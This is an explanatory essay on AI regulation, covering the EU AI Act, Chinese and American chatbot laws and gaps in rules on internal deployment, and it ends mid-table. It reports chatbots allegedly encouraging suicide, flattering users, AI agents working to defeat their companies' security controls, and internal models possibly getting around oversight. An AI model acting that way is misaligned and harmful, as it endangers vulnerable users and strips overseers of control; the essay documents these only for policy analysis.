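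Both sides could be right. Suppose that 50 of 100 people in one group will reoffend, and 20 of 100 in another. A score flags 50 people in the first group and 20 in the second, and 70 percent of those flagged in each group reoffend. It wrongly flags 15 of the 50 people in the first group who will not reoffend, or 30 percent, but only 6 of the 80 in the second, or 7.5 percent. Cleaner data would not close that gap unless it made the score nearly perfect.

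Similar complaints followed about decisions in hiring, credit and welfare. In 2018 Reuters reported that Amazon had abandoned an experimental hiring program that marked down CVs containing the word "women's", because it had learned from ten years of mostly male applicants. In 2019 customers complained that the Apple Card gave women lower credit limits than their husbands, though New York's financial regulator later found no unlawful discrimination. The Dutch government resigned in January 2021 after its tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, partly by using a risk-scoring system.

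Police use of face recognition raised the worry about bias too. In 2018 the researchers Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph. The programs were wrong for up to 34.7 percent of darker-skinned women and at most 0.8 percent of lighter-skinned men. In January 2020 Detroit police arrested an innocent man, Robert Williams, after a false match. But face recognition also raised a worry about surveillance, and that worry grows as the programs improve. In 2019 San Francisco barred its own agencies from using the technology.

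Driverless cars brought in physical safety. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was crossing a road in Tempe, Arizona.

Apart from the cars, most of these systems helped an official or a company make a decision about a person. Wang and Barocas (2025) argue in *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* that this shared function let regulators use a common set of remedies, such as notice, explanation and protection from discrimination. The White House proposed much the same list in its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT's release.

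### The Commission's 2021 proposal

The clearest record of how regulators saw AI before the consumer chatbot is the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, adopted on 21 April 2021. The proposal sorted AI by use and set stricter rules for riskier uses. Before adopting it, the Commission had appointed 52 experts in 2018 to write ethics guidelines and received 1,215 responses to a policy paper it published in February 2020.

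In 2021 the European Commission proposed to ban four AI practices: manipulating people subliminally in ways likely to harm them, exploiting the vulnerabilities of groups such as children, "social scoring" of citizens by public authorities, and, with exceptions, live face recognition (or similar identification) by police in public places. High-risk uses would be legal if the provider met requirements on data quality, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and security. Everything else would face light duties or none. *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), an official summary from the European Parliament, gives spam filters and video games as examples of AI that the Commission would leave alone.

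The high-risk list matches the public cases closely.

| Use | Main worry | Treatment in the 2021 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting reoffending | Bias | High-risk |
| Hiring and managing workers | Bias | High-risk |
| Credit scoring | Bias | High-risk, except for small providers' own use |
| Deciding on public benefits | Bias, unfair refusal | High-risk |
| Face recognition by police | Surveillance, bias | Live use in public mostly banned, other remote identification high-risk |
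| Driverless cars | Physical safety | Left to existing laws on cars |
| Chatbots | Deception | Tell people that they are dealing with AI |

The Commission left cars out because the EU already had detailed vehicle safety law, and it wanted legislators to add the new requirements to that law later. So the best-known fatal accident involving AI had little direct effect on the proposal.

The European Commission's 2021 proposal for an AI Act took its method from EU product safety law, and much of its wording from a 2008 decision that serves as a template for such laws. Makers of toys, lifts and gas appliances have to check that a product meets the EU's essential requirements, sign a declaration and attach the CE mark, after which national authorities can inspect what is on sale. Under the proposal, AI that served as a safety component of a regulated product would go through that product's existing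 checks, which usually involve an outside assessor. Providers of stand-alone high-risk systems, such as software for hiring or credit scoring, would do the check themselves, except that providers of remote biometric identification might need an outside assessor.

The criterion for deciding which rules applied to a system also came from product-safety law. A system's class would depend on its "intended purpose", the use its provider designed it for. This works well for software sold to sort job applicants, because the seller knows the purpose and can test for it.

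Officials planned only for new uses of AI that resembled the old ones. The Commission could add uses to the high-risk list, but only within eight areas fixed in the proposal, such as employment, policing and education. Adding a ninth area would require an amendment to the law.

Europe's idea of AI seems to have come partly from a worry about automated decisions that predates COMPAS and face recognition. A 1995 EU directive gave people some protection against decisions made about them by a computer alone, including decisions on credit and performance at work, and the General Data Protection Regulation of 2016 carried this over. COMPAS and face recognition probably strengthened that worry and influenced which uses went on the list.

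### One duty for chatbots

In 2021 the Commission was already using chatbots as its example of "limited risk" AI, in an announcement that the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reprinted in *EU Commission proposes first ever legal framework to regulate AI*. Providers would have to design systems that interact with people so that users know they are dealing with a machine, unless this is obvious. Systems legally authorised to detect crime would be exempt, unless the public could use them to report an offence.

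The duty, one paragraph in a long bill, addressed the risk that someone might mistake a machine for a person, but not what the machine might tell them once they knew. That was a reasonable estimate of the danger from the customer-service chatbots of 2021, which mostly answered from scripts.

The Commission also knew that AI could produce text and pictures. It listed "content" among the outputs in its definition of AI and proposed requiring people who publish realistic fake images, audio or video to disclose that the material is artificial.

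### How general-purpose models entered the negotiation

A general-purpose model, such as the language model behind ChatGPT, can do many different tasks. A law that depends on intended purpose is hard to apply to such a model, because the developer may not intend it for any particular purpose.

EU negotiators were already considering general-purpose AI a year before ChatGPT. In November 2021 Slovenia, which then chaired the Council of the EU, circulated a compromise text of the AI Act, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021). It added an article under which general-purpose AI would count as having no intended purpose, so selling or using it would not trigger any of the law's requirements. The same text added the phrase "generative AI systems" to the definition of AI, so the drafters knew of the technology when they proposed to exempt its general-purpose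 form.

The Council had moved away from that exemption by 6 December 2022, when it agreed its negotiating position. According to its press release, *Council of EU* (2022), some of the requirements for high-risk systems would apply to general-purpose AI that could become part of such a system, but only after the Commission had consulted, assessed the impact and written a further act. ChatGPT cannot have caused the change, because officials had drafted the text before its release six days earlier.

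The consumer chatbot's influence is easier to see in the European Parliament. When the political groups settled their common position in April 2023, Agence Europe's *European Parliament political groups agree on a common position on future legislation* reported that newly released AI systems had prompted the lead negotiators to do more about general-purpose AI. Some members wanted a separate law for it.

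In May 2023, two European Parliament committees voted 84 to 7 for a draft of the AI Act that placed duties on developers of foundation models, another name for large general-purpose models. According to the Parliament's press release, these developers would have to assess and reduce risks and register their models. Developers of generative models such as GPT would also have to disclose that content came from AI, design their models not to produce illegal content, and publish summaries of the copyrighted material used in training.

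The committees also went much further on the older worries, voting to ban predictive policing, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and the mass collection of face images from the internet. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, foundation models would not count as high-risk unless someone built them directly into a high-risk system, so the 2021 categories did not change. The full Parliament adopted its position in June by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, as SCL's *European Parliament adopts AI Act with overwhelming majority* (2023) reports. Negotiators for the Council and Parliament reached a deal that December after three days of talks.

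The scholarly introduction *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024* connects the rules on general-purpose models with the rapid spread of generative AI. That spread does explain the rules' strength, but negotiators were already discussing such models before ChatGPT. ChatGPT mostly turned a technical question about who should comply into one that politicians wanted to be seen answering.

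### What the final Act added

| Part of the law | 2021 proposal | 2024 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Banned practices | Four | Eight, including the mass collection of face images |
| High-risk uses | Safety parts of regulated products, and uses in eight listed areas | The same two groups, with an exemption for systems that pose no significant risk |
| Chatbots | Tell people that they are dealing with AI | The same duty |
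| All general-purpose models | No separate rules | Technical documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of training data |
| Models with "systemic risk" | No separate rules | Testing, risk reduction, incident reports and cybersecurity |

Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model has systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Since capability is hard to measure, the Act presumes it for any such model whose training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps. Ten thousand chips, each sustaining 10¹⁵ operations a second, would reach that threshold in under twelve days. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) put the cost of a training run that size at tens of millions of euros. The Commission may change the threshold as the technology develops, and a developer whose model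 crosses it may argue that the model should not be classed as having systemic risk.

The 2021 proposal had no trigger like this one. Its trigger depended on what a system was for, while this one depends on how much computing went into making the system, so it is process-based. Like the American test for plant-pest DNA in engineered crops, it is a proxy for something regulators cannot easily observe, but it is a better proxy because more computing does tend to produce a more capable model.

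The list of risks also grew. In the Act's preamble, legislators mention help with chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control over a model. None of these came from the cases about bail or hiring, and they have little to do with conversation either.

### Lock-in, or a change of framing?

The EU kept its first framing of AI and added a second. Political scientists call this layering, where legislators add new rules without removing the old ones. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, describe the result as a system of conformity checks modelled on product-safety law, with a separate framework for general-purpose models that lawmakers introduced later.

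The survival of the 2021 structure is weak evidence of lock-in. Employers were still using software to screen applicants and police were still using face recognition, so the old risks had not gone away. Hardly anyone in the negotiation tried and failed to remove the high-risk rules.

The case for lock-in is stronger for the form of the new rules. Members of Parliament who wanted a separate law for general-purpose AI would have had to wait for the Commission to propose one, with European elections due in June 2024. Adding to the nearly finished bill was much easier. Pierson describes this kind of switching cost, but here it affected where the rules were placed more than what they required. The change was also quick. The Council's text of November 2021 would have exempted general-purpose AI completely, and by June 2024 it had its own chapter.

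The duties on general-purpose models, which were added after the Commission drafted the high-risk rules, have applied since August 2025. The EU has postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, largely because the technical standards were not ready. The amendments that postponed them kept the systemic-risk category in the Act, as the July 2026 consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 51* shows.

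### Does generative AI need its own rules?

Some people think generative AI, which produces text, images or other content, needs new laws and perhaps a dedicated agency. Others regard it as a normal technology and would rather strengthen the agencies that already deal with employment, credit and housing. Wang and Barocas take a middle position. They think many existing tools fail for generative AI but are wary of rules aimed at the models themselves.

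The argument starts from how developers build predictive and generative systems. A predictive system learns one task from examples with known answers, such as past loans marked as repaid or not. A generative model learns by filling in missing pieces of its training data, which enables it to do many tasks nobody trained it for.

A general-purpose model is much harder to audit than a lending model. The developer of a lending model can hold back some past loans, have the model predict their outcomes and count the errors, and another auditor can repeat the test. No set of right answers covers everything people may ask of a general-purpose model, and its performance on one task can change with the wording of a request or with further training by a customer. Its uses also fall under unrelated bodies of law. A children's story may raise copyright questions, while advice on growing a virus raises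 questions of weapons control.

Rules that cover all these uses have to rely on what the uses share, which is mostly technical, such as the amount of computing. Wang and Barocas expect such rules to be "broad in scope, but shallow in substance". They think a computing threshold will miss systems that spread misinformation using little computing and catch harmless ones such as climate models. The first is a fair criticism of the EU AI Act's threshold, and developers have also learned to get more capability from less computing. The second doesn't apply, because that threshold covers only general-purpose models.

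They also compare such thresholds with Europe's rules on genetically modified crops, which they say pushed seed companies towards using chemicals and radiation to cause random mutations. Those methods were decades old when the EU exempted them, so the rules may mainly have preserved an existing practice. The comparison still supports the narrower point that companies can avoid a process-based rule by changing the process.

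Wang and Barocas accept rules on the technology itself when a harm is severe and plausible, rules on its uses would not work, and the benefits of regulating the technology outweigh the drawbacks. Biological weapons may meet that test, since a rule on use comes too late once someone has released a pathogen. If so, Wang and Barocas disagree with supporters of systemic-risk rules mainly about how many dangers qualify.

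Gardhouse and colleagues think the Act's approach arguably suits generative AI as well as older systems, and most of their criticism is of its treatment of AI agents. But even an ordinary use of a chatbot can fit the 2021 categories awkwardly. For example, an employer might use a general-purpose chatbot to rank job applicants, which is a high-risk use that the chatbot's developer never offered it for. Under the final Act, a company that changes a system's purpose in this way takes on the provider's legal duties, so the employer would have to document and test a system that it did not build and cannot inspect. The Act's new chapter helps a little by requiring model developers to give technical information to companies that build their models into other products.

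## What rules and public expectations has the consumer chatbot produced?

The EU adapted a bill it was already working on when ChatGPT appeared. China and American states wrote new rules specifically for chatbots, in response to different concerns.

China was the first to act, and its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, published draft rules on generative AI in April 2023, less than five months after ChatGPT's release. It issued the final version with six other agencies that July. The Library of Congress' *China* (2023) describes the rules as covering services "such as ChatGPT". The Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) apply to services that offer generated text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China. They exempt companies and universities that develop or use the technology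 without offering it to the public.

Most of the duties extended China's older controls on online content. Providers must uphold "Core Socialist Values", use lawful training data and, if their service could sway public opinion, carry out a security assessment. China had already finished rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes before ChatGPT came out, so regulators mainly applied an existing approach to a new product. One clause told providers to keep minors from relying too much on the services, but Singer and Sheehan (2026) note in *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them* that it came without details or enforcement.

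Three years later, in December 2025, the regulator published separate draft rules on dependence, covering "anthropomorphic" AI. The final version took effect on 15 July 2026 and applies to services that imitate a human personality to provide ongoing emotional interaction. Singer and Sheehan thought the draft's definition could cover nearly every public chatbot, but the final rules exclude customer service, question answering, work assistants and education, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026). The draft would also have required a human to take over any conversation in which a user clearly raised self-harm. The final rules instead require a provider that detects a threat to life to intervene and contact the user's guardian or emergency contact.

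China's rules on anthropomorphic AI services bar providers from offering minors virtual partners or family members, and require them to remind users of the time after every two hours of continuous use. The maximum fine is 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), so an order to suspend the service is the more serious penalty. The rules also encourage companies to develop companionship services for the elderly, as Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026) reports.

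### The lawsuits behind the American laws

In October 2024 a Florida mother sued Google and Character.AI, whose app lets people talk to invented characters. Her teenage son had died by suicide, and she alleged that a character he was deeply attached to had subtly encouraged his suicidal thoughts. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager who had also died by suicide, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had discouraged him from turning to them for help. Another suit alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the delusions of a Connecticut man who killed his mother and himself.

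Character.AI and Google settled the Florida case and several others in early 2026, so no court decided whether the chatbot had contributed to the death.

Other suits concern different harms. In May 2026 Pennsylvania sued Character.AI over a chatbot that allegedly posed as a licensed mental-health professional. *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) reports that in October eight states sued OpenAI under their consumer protection laws, accusing it of hurting children and deceiving adults. Less publicised cases concern privacy. Baker Botts' *AI Chatbot Regulation* (2026) counts 30 suits in 2025 that accused companies of using chatbots to intercept conversations illegally, up from two in 2021.

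The lawsuits over deaths explain the timing of the state laws better than ChatGPT's release does. California's first companion chatbot bill came in January 2025, more than two years after ChatGPT but three months after the Florida suit. The California Senate Judiciary Committee (2026) cited incidents of self-harm and suicide as background to the next round of bills. The Florida case also involved a companion app, which was never the public's main picture of AI. Singer and Sheehan found that Chinese policy circles often cite the Florida case, although China has had no comparably publicised death linked to a chatbot.

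### How California's SB 243 works

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) has been in force since 1 January 2026. It defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives adaptive, human-like answers and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by sustaining a relationship over several conversations.

Because SB 243's definition uses the word "capable", a chatbot can fall under the law even if nobody designed it for company. The Commission's 2021 proposal, by contrast, classified AI by the purpose its provider intended. Eichen and Leong (2026) conclude in *Adam's Law* that SB 243's definition probably covers some general-purpose chatbots, because they remember past conversations and will act as a friend if asked. The statute exempts bots used only for customer service, productivity or technical help. It also exempts video-game characters that can talk only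 about the game, and simple voice assistants.

New York had already passed a narrower law, which took effect on 5 November 2025. According to Mitrani's *New York's AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect*, it covers a system that remembers earlier conversations, asks unprompted questions about feelings and sustains a dialogue on personal matters. An assistant that remembers a user but never asks how the user feels would fall outside New York's definition but might still meet California's.

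SB 243 sorts its duties by whom they protect.

| Protected group | What the company must do |
|---|---|
| Anyone who could mistake the chatbot for a person | Say clearly that it is artificial |
| All users | Keep and publish a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content, which includes referring users in distress to a crisis service |
| Users the company knows are minors | Say that they are talking to AI, remind them every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable steps against sexual content |

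From July 2027, companies must also report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many crisis referrals they made. This number will be hard to interpret because it will rise both when a company gets better at noticing distress and when its users are getting worse. Companies do not have to report what happened to the people they referred.

SB 243 relies on private lawsuits. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal fees. New York instead leaves enforcement to its attorney general, who can seek up to $15,000 a day.

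The weakest part of SB 243 was the word "knows", because a company that never asked users' ages could avoid learning that any of them were minors, and so avoid the law's extra duties to minors.

### Stricter rules for children

On 10 September 2026, California's Governor Newsom signed SB 1119, named Adam's Law after Adam Raine. It requires companies either to determine each user's age or to give everyone the protections meant for children. By default, children are limited to one hour per session and two hours a day, and only a parent can change these limits (GovBuddy, *SB 1119*, 2026). Memory of past conversations is off by default, with some exceptions for those aged 16 and over. Companies must take reasonable measures against 14 kinds of chatbot behaviour, including simulating romantic interest, claiming to have feelings and discouraging a child from talking to a suitable adult. Larger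 companies will need independent audits, the first by 2029.

Adam's Law seems to leave a six-month gap in California's companion chatbot rules for minors. It deletes SB 243's duties towards known minors when it takes effect on 1 January 2027, but most of the replacements start on 1 July. Until then, the state's companion chatbot statutes would contain neither the break reminder nor the rule on sexual content, although the suicide protocol would still protect users of all ages.

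The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), which Governor Hochul signed on 28 October, covers any generative AI system that holds an ongoing conversation and adapts to the user, which clearly includes ChatGPT. Companies must check that a user is an adult before offering any of a dozen listed features, including flattery, replies framed as the chatbot's personal opinions, and the use of personal details the user gave more than twelve hours earlier. A homework assistant that told a 15-year-old "I think this is a great opening" could arguably break two of these rules. The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation, close to the largest fine available under the Chinese companion rules.

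| Law | Trigger | In force |
|---|---|---|
| China, generative AI | Offering the service to the public | August 2023 |
| New York, first law | Imitating a sustained human relationship | November 2025 |
| California, SB 243 | Being capable of meeting social needs | January 2026 |
| China, human-like AI | Providing ongoing emotional interaction | July 2026 |
| New York, S 9051-B | Holding an ongoing, adaptive conversation | From January 2027 |
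| California, Adam's Law | Same as SB 243 | From January 2027, most duties from July |

California rewrote most of the duties it imposes towards children but kept its 2025 definition of a companion chatbot. The definition that triggers a law might become fixed this way, as each new statute borrows it from the last. A legislature can also widen its definition within a year, as New York did.

Much of the content of the chatbot laws came from laws on social media. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* (Lecher, 2026) describes the chatbot limits as part of the same package as limits on teenagers' social media. Adam's Law also borrows one of its age tests from California's 2024 law on social media. Hochul presented New York's law as building on the state's law against addictive feeds (LaCasse, *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety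 bill*). China had long limited minors' time on video games. Lawmakers in both countries already regarded some technology as harmful to children because it holds their attention, and they put chatbots in the same category.

### Nearly a hundred bills

*The Chatbot Moment* (2026), from the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, listed 98 chatbot bills in 34 states and three federal proposals in March 2026, when many legislatures were still in session. *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026) gives the same figures. In August, *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026) cited the forum's count as nearly 100 state bills, but the true total by then was probably higher.

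Governors had signed 16 of the laws in the tracker. Adam's Law and New York's second companion law bring the total to at least 18 laws in 15 states. The tracker records signatures, not effective dates. Republicans sponsored the laws in Georgia, Nebraska, New Hampshire and Utah, and Democrats sponsored most of the others. At least 14 of the 16 require some notice that the user is talking to a machine, which was the only duty the European Commission proposed for chatbots in 2021.

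The tracker covers only chatbot bills, so it has no comparable total for bills aimed at frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems. Enacted laws allow a rough comparison. By the end of 2025, five states in the tracker had passed chatbot laws, and two, California and New York, had passed laws against catastrophic risks from frontier models. Ten more states passed chatbot laws in 2026.

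This does not show that legislators care much more about chatbots than about frontier models. California's frontier law already covers most of the American companies that build such models, so another state would gain little by copying it. A chatbot law protects only the residents of the state that passes it, so other states still have a reason to pass their own. Many of the chatbot bills also resemble one another, and adopting a tested text is much easier than writing a new one.

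### Congress and the Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer protection agency, opened an inquiry in September 2025 into how companion chatbots affect children and teenagers. It ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI, to explain how they test for harm and make money from users' attention. The FTC used its power to demand information for study, so the inquiry imposes no rules or penalties. *Does Your Chatbot Have Trust Issues?* (Loring and Ramsden, 2026) points out that the agency can still bring cases against deceptive or unfair chatbots under the general law it enforces.

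Several federal bills advanced in 2026, but none appears to have become law by early December. The GUARD Act, which a Senate committee passed unanimously in April, would bar everyone under 18 from AI companions. The CHATBOT Act, from Republican Ted Cruz and Democrat Brian Schatz, relies more on parental controls. In June the House passed the KIDS Act, a package on children's online safety. Its chatbot provisions would require disclosure, a break after three hours and mental-health safeguards, according to IAPP's *As chatbots go mainstream, new laws proliferate*, though much of this was already in state law.

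### Is the attention deserved?

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users then, so that was about 1.2 million people a week. The estimate doesn't measure how many people the chatbot harmed. Any group of 800 million includes many people in crisis, and some of them may have got useful help from the chatbot. But with this many people involved, even a small change in how it responds could affect a great many of them.

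EPIC, an American privacy group, lists documented harms ranging from bad medical advice to delusions and suicide. It argues that a chatbot is a product, so its maker should be liable for injuries it causes, just as a manufacturer is liable if its charger starts a fire. More than 70 organisations have endorsed a model bill that EPIC wrote with two other groups. Ambrose, whose Washington think tank generally opposes heavy regulation of technology, rejects most of the bills but still thinks that recent deaths and violence "establish a clear need" for effective rules.

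A study in *Science* found that chatbots were 49 percent more sycophantic than people, and that users preferred and trusted the flattering answers. Loring and Ramsden treat this as a reason for regulators to look more closely, while Ambrose argues that rules against flattery would remove what many users want. But Ambrose also notes that users preferred the flattery even when the advice was bad, which weakens the argument because it suggests that competition between companies will not correct the problem.

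Ambrose is more persuasive about disclosure. Most people click through warnings without reading them, and Character.AI's chats already included a reminder that what the characters said was made up. Disclosure, the most common duty in the state laws, may therefore be among the least useful.

Age checks create problems for adults. Someone who wants to ask about an illness or an abusive partner may not want to show a passport or their face first, and some adults have no government identification. New York partly addresses this by requiring companies to offer at least one method that avoids government documents or preserves anonymity, and normally to delete the data after the check. Teenagers have privacy interests too. Ambrose worries that bills giving parents access to chat logs would expose children who are asking about their sexuality, or whose parents are the cause of their problems.

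Vague legal terms could lead companies to withdraw useful features. Justine Gluck, one of the tracker's compilers, told Levy that New York's law leaves unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". The App Association, a trade group, makes a similar complaint about S7263, a New York bill that would make companies liable when a chatbot gives "substantive" advice that only a licensed professional may give. In the group's example, a parent asking when a child's rash needs urgent care might get no answer. The group represents firms that would have to pay for compliance, but its example is a fair reading of the bill.

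American courts may resolve some of this by deciding whether a chatbot's words are speech. If they are, the First Amendment will make it hard for states to ban flattery by chatbots or limit how long teenagers use them. If courts instead treat a harmful chatbot like any other defective product, ordinary product law applies. In May 2025 the judge in the Florida case let most of the case proceed and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. The case settled before a higher court could rule.

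### What people think AI is

The available polls only partly support the idea that the chatbot has fixed how the public thinks of AI. If it has, people surveyed should describe AI mainly as something that talks.

The Pew Research Center provided a baseline in December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT's release, when it asked Americans which of six everyday things used AI. About as many picked a customer-service chatbot (65 percent) as a fitness tracker (68 percent) or shopping recommendations (64 percent).

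For *From Tools to Thieves* (2025), Myra Cheng and colleagues asked thousands of Americans over the course of a year for a metaphor for AI. Common answers included a tool, a brain and a thief, and the metaphors became warmer and more human-like over time. This change would be expected if people were increasingly picturing something that converses. But the researchers did not ask which product people had in mind, and films about robots could have had the same effect.

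Most people also have less direct experience with chatbots than the publicity suggests. Pew found in early 2025 that 34 percent of American adults, and 58 percent of those under 30, had used ChatGPT. The majority who had not must have formed much of their impression from news stories and other people's accounts.

People who use AI mostly want information. In a July 2025 poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, 60 percent of American adults had used AI to search for information and 16 percent had used it for companionship. Among those under 30, a quarter had used it for companionship. A study of ChatGPT conversations by OpenAI and academic economists, published that September, found that only 1.9 percent of messages were about relationships and personal reflection, though that is still around 340 million of the 18 billion messages sent each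 week. The study left out users under 18, the group that most of the new laws protect. Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, found in 2025 that 72 percent of American teenagers had tried an AI companion.

The public's fears are broader than the state laws. In a 2025 Pew survey, half of Americans were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, and 57 percent rated its risks to society as high. The most common reason people gave for rating the risks as high was that AI would weaken people's skills and their connections with one another. Smaller shares mentioned false information and loss of human control. The worries about skills and connections could come from chatbots that write essays and keep people company, but they could also come from the automation of office work.

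The Cicero Institute, a Texan think tank that favours light regulation, asserts in *Chatbots are not AI* that public talk about AI is usually about chatbots, and that regulating on that basis would slow progress in medicine, robotics and logistics. It gives no survey data for the first claim. The second claim does not fit the state laws well, because most of them define a chatbot or companion quite specifically. A program that predicts protein structures does not converse with anyone, so none of these laws covers it.

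Researchers do not appear to have tested directly whether picturing a chatbot changes which rules people support. A good model would be Baron and Herzog's experiments on nuclear weapons and nuclear energy. Researchers could randomly assign people to read about a chatbot that befriends a teenager, an AI agent that moves money between accounts, or a laboratory system that the public never sees, then ask everyone the same questions about age checks, safety tests and limits on development. If the chatbot group asked for more age checks and fewer limits on development than the other groups, the best-known use of AI would be shaping policy preferences as well as impressions. Repeating the questions a month later would show whether the difference lasted.

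## Which risks do rules built around released products miss?

A law on companion chatbots applies once a company offers a chatbot to the public. But AI companies also use their own models internally, often before any customer sees them, and they never release some of them. This internal use is called internal deployment.

Internal deployment can be riskier than releasing the same model. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, note that companies often give their own researchers "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request. An internal research system may also read private code, start training runs and direct other AI systems, whereas a public chatbot can't run code on its maker's servers. Employees with the right permissions can rewrite the internal system's instructions, so a careless or malicious employee could make it do harm. Internal use also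 affects later products, because companies use existing models to help build new ones. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in 2025 that AI was writing about 90 percent of the company's code.

### Three gaps in four sets of rules

Kwon and Casper found the same three gaps in all four sets of enacted or proposed rules they compared: the EU's AI Act with its code of practice, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, and the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that two American senators introduced in September 2025 and Congress has not passed. The code of practice is a voluntary document on how developers can meet the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models.

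The scope of the rules is often unclear. SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so a developer must publish a report on a new model only when it releases the model. The law also covers some internal use. A large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, including the risk that a model used internally gets around the company's oversight. The framework must also explain how the developer reviews its safeguards before using a model "extensively internally". But the legislature did not define "extensively", so a company with fifty engineers using a model every day could still argue that its use was not extensive.

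In Europe, it is unclear whether the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models apply to models used only inside the company that developed them. The Act covers systems that a company puts into service "for own use", but those duties start when a developer places a model on the market. Kwon and Casper rely on a paragraph of the Act's preamble that counts a model as on the market if its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. The same paragraph exempts purely internal processes that are not essential to a product and do not affect people's rights, but adds that models with systemic risk should always meet their duties. Regulators and companies could therefore both cite the paragraph to support their positions.

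The rules also rely on checks at fixed moments. A released model tends to change in distinct versions, because customers need it to behave predictably, but an internal one can change every day. In Kwon and Casper's example, a company assesses a system in January, then spends February training it further and connecting it to new tools. By March its abilities may be quite different, yet the company does not have to make a new disclosure if it judged each change too small to matter. Under the American state laws, the company itself writes the criteria for which changes matter. The European code requires a new assessment when a model's capabilities change materially, but the developer also decides what is material.

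The last gap is that regulators cannot see which internal systems exist. Customers complain about released products, researchers test them and journalists write about them, but none of this happens with internal systems. A regulator needs information about a model to show that the law covers it, but often cannot demand that information until it has shown that the law applies. The federal bill would let the Department of Energy demand code, training data and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), but officials would first have to know whom to ask.

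| Rules | How they reach AI that never leaves the company | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Probably cover it once the company puts a system into service for its own use | Scope untested, and detailed model reports come due only when a model goes on the market |
| California, SB 53 | Published framework, plus confidential summaries of internal risk assessments, normally every three months | No register of developers, and "extensively" has no definition |
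| New York, RAISE Act | Same as California, plus registration | The register lists developers but not their internal models |
| Federal bill | Developers must hand over material on request | The sanction is a ban on release, which means little for a model that nobody plans to release |

### The American state laws in late 2026

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's law follows on 1 January 2027. Governor Hochul signed the original New York law with a memorandum complaining of duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes how amendments in March 2026 made it track California's closely. New York still requires faster reporting of serious incidents, within 72 hours rather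 than California's 15 days. Both states set a 24-hour limit when lives are in immediate danger.

Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports that registration opened on 10 November, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A week later the attorney general announced a unit to enforce the law (EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services runs the register and can write rules, so it might be able to define "extensively" without new legislation. A similar law in Illinois starts in 2027.

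SB 53 has been weakest at checking what companies report. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a campaign group, complained in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that enforcement would depend on press stories, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. In September 2026 Governor Newsom signed a law under which California will certify independent organisations to review AI models, but certification does not by itself oblige developers to hire one.

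Later that month, Newsom's *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026) cited AI agents that had worked to defeat their companies' security controls. The order tells state agencies to recommend amendments to existing law, including a wider definition of the incidents that developers must report. It also revives the idea of a "kill switch" from a bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, according to *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026). In November, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced the state's next steps towards mandatory safety standards. These are still plans, and the 2025 definitions stand until the legislature changes them.

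### One model in three jobs

Suppose a company with more than $500 million in annual revenue trains a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. It could sell the model as a companion app, keep it as a research agent for its own staff, or sell it as an errand agent that fills in forms and buys things for customers on other people's websites. The table treats each of these as the model's only use.

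| Duty | Companion app | Staff-only research agent | Errand agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a framework for catastrophic risk (California, New York) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a report on the model at release (California, New York) | Yes | No | Yes |
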